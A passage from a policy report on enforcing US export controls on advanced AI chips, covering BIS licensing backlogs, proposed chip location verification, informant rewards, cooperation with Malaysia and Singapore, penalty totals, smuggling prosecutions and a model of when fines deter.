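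The average may also leave out the longest delays, because an application that BIS neither approves nor refuses does not count as processed. Warren cited reports that BIS was holding some applications indefinitely, and asked how many it had received and how many it had processed. Bloomberg reported that shortly after the administration took office, officials told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and that the pause lasted for months. Kessler told his staff in February 2026 that there was no pause.

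Bloomberg's sources also said that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license, whereas earlier under secretaries rarely got involved in individual cases. The person familiar with BIS agreed that the administration had taken more control but denied that this caused a backlog.

Chip companies reported longer waits. In data the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, collected from its members, the average wait was 76 days in the first half of 2025 for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The person familiar with BIS said such exports need a license only if the item could go into missiles or the user is on a US blacklist. These applications may therefore be harder cases than most.

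BIS estimates that the November rule adds only about a hundred license applications a year, but data centers that already serve large Chinese customers need their licenses by February 17, 2027. If review took the average 62 days, a data center that applied after December 17 would not have an answer in time.

Sheppard Mullin, a law firm, notes that the budget request does not address the license backlog. The request includes 38 engineers and technical experts for the licensing unit, but Kessler described their job as supporting enforcement cases. More inspectors would not shorten the wait for a license, and long waits also harm security by giving buyers a reason to look for suppliers that do not require a license.

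GAO also found weaknesses in how BIS works with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, which help review license applications. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers but keeps them on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff can open. Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on from seven licenses. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. Such removals matter for H200 sales to China because the safeguards on those sales are almost entirely license conditions.

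### Location checks built into chips

If chips could transmit their location, BIS would not have to visit every data center. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the location of advanced chips before they are exported. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

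Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method that researchers favor. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

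greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometers away. It could be in Johor but not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometers away and would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem further away. A relay in Johor would not help, since the message would still have to travel to the chip and back. To evade the check, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or keep the chip offline.

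BIS could also learn something from an offline chip, because a legitimate data center would normally let its chips answer. But honest operators also switch machines off for repairs or keep them on closed networks, so someone, in many cases a BIS official, would have to find out why a chip isn't responding. The checks would help BIS choose much better which sites to visit, but they wouldn't replace the visits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, similarly claims that location checks would let BIS concentrate its limited resources and approve more exports.

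The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade association, disagreed, and in March 2026 called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's own software supports Foster's account. The company introduced a product called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in.

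On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department will be able to use the software's data in audits and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, it does not send its data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. A smuggler who controls the servers can also leave it off.

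A case that became public the same day shows how location checks could help. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte could trace them only after someone had found them. With regular location checks, the chips would have stopped responding or responded too slowly within days of leaving Malaysia.

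How much the bill would achieve depends on what counts as verification. The draft accepts inspections of facilities, statements by companies or location signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest to evade, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, also found them the cheapest. Company statements are much less reliable, since the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly gave such assurances. If the Commerce Department let exporters rely on statements, the law would add little to existing paperwork, which smugglers already know how to forge.

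Even with signals, the system would locate chips but could not disable them. Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips should need a license to operate and should check it before going online. Location checks also cannot detect renting, so an H100 in Osaka would pass whether a Japanese university or the Hangzhou company was using it.

The bill has broad support. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, negotiators cleared it and two other chip bills for the final defense package, which Congress has yet to pass. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which may allow something weaker than signals.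 If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to write the detailed rules, and chips already abroad would mostly remain as they are.

### Rewards for informants

People who work for a smuggler or a data center can know things that inspectors and data from the chips cannot reveal. A warehouse worker may see servers going into unmarked boxes, and an administrator may know which Chinese company is behind an account. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay such people for information about export violations and protect them from retaliation. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which the Senate passed unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a May 2026 announcement from Warner's office.

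The bill then went to the House, where Congress Docket's page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no vote. It is not among the three bills in the defense package. BIS may be able to pay some informers before the bill passes, since the Senate's draft spending bill would let the agency spend money on "awards of compensation to informers" under ECRA.

Rewards suit chip smuggling well. Smuggled chips sell for up to twice their list price, so everyone involved has a financial reason to keep quiet, and a reward gives some of them a reason to talk. But the enforcement unit already has too many leads, and without more investigators the program might mainly add to the backlog. Still, a specific tip from an insider should take less time to check than a suspicious pattern in shipping records.

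### What Malaysia and Singapore can do

Malaysian and Singaporean officials can search a warehouse, stop a container at the port and arrest the person who signed the papers, none of which BIS can do there. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country. Sending such chips on to China without a permit is therefore an offense under Malaysian law as well as American law, and Malaysian customs officers can enforce it. The system still depends on honest declarations, and smugglers who label servers as ordinary electronics will not apply for a permit.

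Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 in a case that reportedly involved chips going to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Transformer. Fraud charges fit cases in which a buyer lied to the seller about where the chips would end up, but they are less useful if the buyer told the truth when it ordered and changed its mind later.

Both governments want American chips to keep arriving, which gives them a reason to help Washington, but much of the demand for their data centers comes from Chinese tenants, which gives them a reason to hold back. The November rule has given them more reason to help, because BIS now considers a government's cooperation on enforcement when it reviews licenses for either country. If Malaysia obstructed inspections, it would risk the supply of chips to its own companies as well as to the Chinese ones. The Office of the US Trade Representative, working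 with BIS, has also secured trade agreements that commit several countries to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement.

Such cooperation requires regular contact between officials, and BIS has lost much of its capacity to maintain that contact. Bloomberg reported in April that the International Policy Office, which BIS had set up to work with allies on export controls, was completely vacant.

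## Fines and prosecutions

When there is evidence that someone broke the export rules, the government can bring a civil case, a criminal case or both. Penalties rose steeply after 2024. Most of the penalty money came from a few established companies, and most cases about smuggled AI chips are at an early stage.

### Who decides

BIS brings civil cases itself. Its assistant secretary for export enforcement decides the agency's position with advice from an internal review board and BIS's lawyers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The maximum fine per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The second figure is higher for any transaction above about $187,000, which a sale of eight H100s at $25,000 each would exceed.

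The Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges, often after an investigation by BIS agents. The maximum criminal penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation. The same conduct can lead to both criminal and administrative cases, as it did for Cadence.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. The company may then take no part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and others may not deal with it in such transactions. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days, without hearing the company first. After certain criminal convictions, a denial can last ten years.

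Both agencies are more lenient with companies that report their own violations. The Justice Department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, did not qualify because it came forward only when the press was about to report its sales to a Russian defense manufacturer. Legal 500's *Too Late For A Declination* (2026) reports that it paid the department about $976,000 and avoided prosecution through a separate agreement. The incentive to self-report matters especially for rented chips, because the evidence is usually in the provider's customer records.

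### What the totals contain

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security compares penalties by calendar year:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

Indictments rose by 45 percent and total penalties about twentyfold, but the typical case did not change as much as the total. Two cases, Cadence and Hansen Helicopters, account for nearly 90 percent of the roughly $279 million in civil and criminal penalties for fiscal 2025. The Hansen case concerned aircraft fraud and unlicensed mechanics and pilots in the Philippines, not chips, and the company's owner forfeited $70 million. The totals also overstate what the government collected, because BIS's figures for Cadence add up to about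 $174 million, roughly $33 million more than the company paid.

The increase in penalties in 2026 also comes from one case. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had already imposed twice as much in civil penalties as in all of 2025, and Applied Materials' $252 million settlement alone is 2.3 times the 2025 total.

BIS counted 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025 and published details of 63, none of which involved AI chips. Based on the descriptions in its table, 28 involved guns or gun parts, many of them bound for Mexico or the Caribbean. Two involved chip design or chip manufacturing for listed Chinese companies. One was Cadence's conviction, and in the other, Lin Chen received four months in prison and a $5,000 fine for exporting chip-making equipment.

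### Applied Materials and Bosch

BIS put a Chinese customer of Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, on the Entity List. To keep the business, Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of machines partly built in the United States to South Korea, then shipped them to China without a license. Its compliance staff relied on "substantial transformation", a customs-law test of which country a product comes from. They reasoned that the work in South Korea had made the machines Korean, and that the machines contained too little controlled American content to fall under the EAR.

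BIS rejected this argument because the EAR do not use that test. In its view the machines were still American, so shipping them from South Korea to China was a reexport. Mondaq notes that BIS also suggested the machines would have been subject to the EAR even if they had become Korean. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the transactions. This is the maximum the law allows, and settlements do not commonly reach it. The company also accepted audits and a suspended denial of its export privileges.

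Bosch's case concerned the foreign direct product rule. Two German subsidiaries supplied sensors and automotive software that they knew were for Huawei. Both products were made in Germany, but they needed a US license because the equipment used to make them was a product of American technology. According to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with a 2020 change to the rule. Bosch reported itself and settled in June 2026 for about $36 million. It was the first company to avoid prosecution under the Justice Department's new policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

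The Applied Materials and Bosch cases were both failures by large manufacturers to apply complicated rules correctly, although Applied Materials had a strong commercial reason to prefer its interpretation. Kessler called the first "illegal transshipment" and the second "diversion", which makes them sound like smuggling. Large manufacturers keep records and can pay, so BIS can prove its case and collect the fine.

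BIS has also penalized smaller software companies. In October 2026, Lambda Research, which sells optical design software, settled 66 alleged violations for $2 million. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that the company had sent Huawei's Japanese subsidiary USB devices that unlocked Lambda's programs, and had left automatic updates running for a customer after BIS listed that customer. BIS increased the penalty because Lambda had no written export procedures and no one in charge of compliance.

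A fine cannot deter a company that believes it is following the law, but it can persuade other companies to spend more on checking whether they comply. They may be getting less help with this from the government. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen. BIS still answers exporters' questions, and it handled 35,516 of their calls and emails in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before.

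### AI chip cases

No jury appears to have returned a verdict in a case about AI chips smuggled to China. The main prosecutions are these:

| Case | Alleged value | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million | One defendant has admitted smuggling, and agents arrested two other people in 2025 |
| Two Chinese nationals, Los Angeles | Not given here | Charged in August 2025 |
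| Four people, Florida | Not given here | Charged over exports from 2023 to 2025 |
| Super Micro, New York | Up to $2.5 billion | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027, one defendant a fugitive |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million | Owner arrested in October 2026 |

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu admitted using his company, Hao Global, to smuggle H100s and H200s. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) reports that the network allegedly took the chips to an American warehouse, removed Nvidia's labels and relabeled them with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The chips would have been disguised while still in the United States, where BIS can inspect them without anyone's permission.

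The Justice Department announced the case on December 8, 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) observes that the dispute over his decision overshadowed the announcement. The decision did not make Hsu's shipments lawful, since exporters still need a license for H200s. But prosecutors may now find it harder to persuade a jury that sending an H200 to China gravely threatens national security.

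The other admission came from Willy Sun, the "fixer" in the Super Micro case. He pleaded guilty under an agreement with prosecutors, but its terms are not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. If the agreement requires him to cooperate, he could be an important witness against Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty.

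The California case shows how long investigations take. Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, is charged with conspiring to violate export law, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, so at least 21 months passed between the last of them and his arrest. Any chips delivered in 2023 will probably be well into their useful life by the time the case reaches court.

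Foreign prosecutors can reach some people whom American prosecutors cannot. In September 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China. Steven Chang, the third defendant in the Super Micro case, worked in the company's Taiwan office.

### When a fine deters

A simple model shows how large the risk of a fine has to be. Suppose a seller makes an illegal sale of value V, and its profit is a share m of that value, so it gains mV. It expects BIS to catch it with probability p and to impose the maximum fine of 2V. The expected fine is p × 2V, and the fine alone makes the sale a bad bet only if

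p × 2V > mV, or p > m/2.

A seller that makes a 50 percent profit on a $10 million sale gains $5 million and risks a fine of up to $20 million, so at the maximum fine it breaks even at a one-in-four chance of being caught. If the profit margin is m and the actual fine is f times the value of the sale, the expected fine exceeds the profit when the chance of being caught, p, is greater than m/f. The break-even chance therefore depends heavily on how close BIS comes to imposing the maximum.

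| Company | What it supplied | Value | Civil penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | Silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03 |
| Integra Technologies, December 2024 | Transistors that reached Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, partly suspended | 0.5 |
| Cadence, July 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | About 2 |
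| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Chip-making machines to a listed Chinese company | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2 |

A seller with a 50 percent profit would come out far ahead if fined at GlobalFoundries' multiple, even if BIS caught it every time, while at Integra's multiple it would break even if caught every time and profit otherwise. Four cases are not a representative sample, and penalties also vary with a company's cooperation and the seriousness of the violation, but the last two cases support BIS's claim that it has become tougher.

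In this model, smugglers' profits can be high enough to offset the risk of a fine. In Epoch AI's example, chips with a list value of $50 million sold for $103 million, a gain of $53 million before expenses. If BIS treated the $103 million as the value of the transaction, the maximum fine would be $206 million, and the seller would break even at a 26 percent chance of being fined. If BIS could prove only the list value, the break-even chance would be 53 percent. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of about a quarter, but that includes cases uncovered by journalists. BIS can't fine everyone journalists expose, so the real chance of a fine is probably lower.

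Delay also weakens fines. If the fine comes five years after the sale and the seller could earn 10 percent a year on its money, the break-even chance of being fined rises from 25 percent to about 40 percent.

The model omits prison, the loss of export privileges and damage to reputation, which can matter more than the fine. An executive may accept a financial risk for the company but not the risk of years in prison. Losing export privileges could cost a manufacturer like Applied Materials far more than $252 million, so the suspended order may be the stronger part of its settlement. Super Micro's shareholders have sued the company, accusing it of hiding its dependence on illicit sales to China, although prosecutors have not charged the company.

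These penalties deter people and companies with something to lose in the United States. A foreign front company has almost no chance of being punished, so raising the maximum penalty would not deter it. The government has to deter the American seller or broker who deals with the company, or stop the chips before they leave the country.

### Is deterrence back?

Kessler told Congress that before the Trump administration, penalties were "anemic" and many companies saw export controls as "a cost of doing business", but that this had changed dramatically. In February, however, Peters (2026), the BIS assistant secretary in charge of enforcement, testified that fines under ECRA "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed maximum of about $374,000 with the $1.2 million allowed under the law on arms exports, and offered to work with Congress on higher penalties.

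Both could be right about different offenders. Large companies have good reason to take BIS more seriously after the Cadence and Applied Materials settlements, but there is much less evidence that smugglers take it more seriously. Cadence's settlement was public by July 2025, yet the indictment alleges that Sun lied to a Commerce Department officer about the dummy servers that December. Penalties can also rise either because enforcement improves or because there are more violations to punish.

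Some members of Congress doubt that fines are the right measure. At the February hearing, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga cited a Reuters report from the night before that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026)). In July, members asked Kessler why BIS was not adding more companies to the Entity List, and he emphasized enforcement instead, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS’s New Enforcement KPI* (2026).

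The critics have the better argument, because fines and listings affect different companies. A fine punishes a seller that the government can reach, usually years later. A listing applies at once to every supplier that follows US law, and BIS can impose it on a Chinese buyer that would never pay a fine. More prosecutions could not have made up for Megaspeed, for example, going unlisted for more than two years after BIS began investigating it.

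### Proposals for higher fines

Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, announced the ECRA Penalty Increase Act in November 2025. It would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million per violation or four times the value of the transaction. Self argued that violators would then face "real, not symbolic, consequences" (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) reports that it approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026. Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, proposed the same increases in a bill that has been in committee since June 24 (BillTrack50, *US S4883*, 2026). The Senate bill is not among the three chip bills that Eastland reports negotiators have agreed to put in the defense package.

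In the model, a maximum fine of 4V would halve the break-even chance, from 25 to 12.5 percent at a 50 percent profit. Under that maximum, Applied Materials could have faced a fine of about $505 million. The higher fixed amount would matter mainly for small shipments, such as a single server. But a higher maximum does not make violators easier to catch, and it has no effect if BIS settles for a small fraction of the maximum, as it did with GlobalFoundries.

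Another bipartisan bill would give the government more time to bring civil and criminal cases. Its sponsor, Representative Ryan Mackenzie, argues that current deadlines can keep investigators from fully uncovering multiyear schemes that use shell companies (Office of Congressman Mackenzie). The bill could save some cases that would otherwise expire, but it would also reduce the pressure to finish cases quickly.

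The Senate version of the penalty bill would apply only to violations committed after it becomes law. Cadence settled five years after its lawyers discovered who its customer was. At that pace, a company that broke the rules in 2027 might not pay a higher fine until the 2030s.
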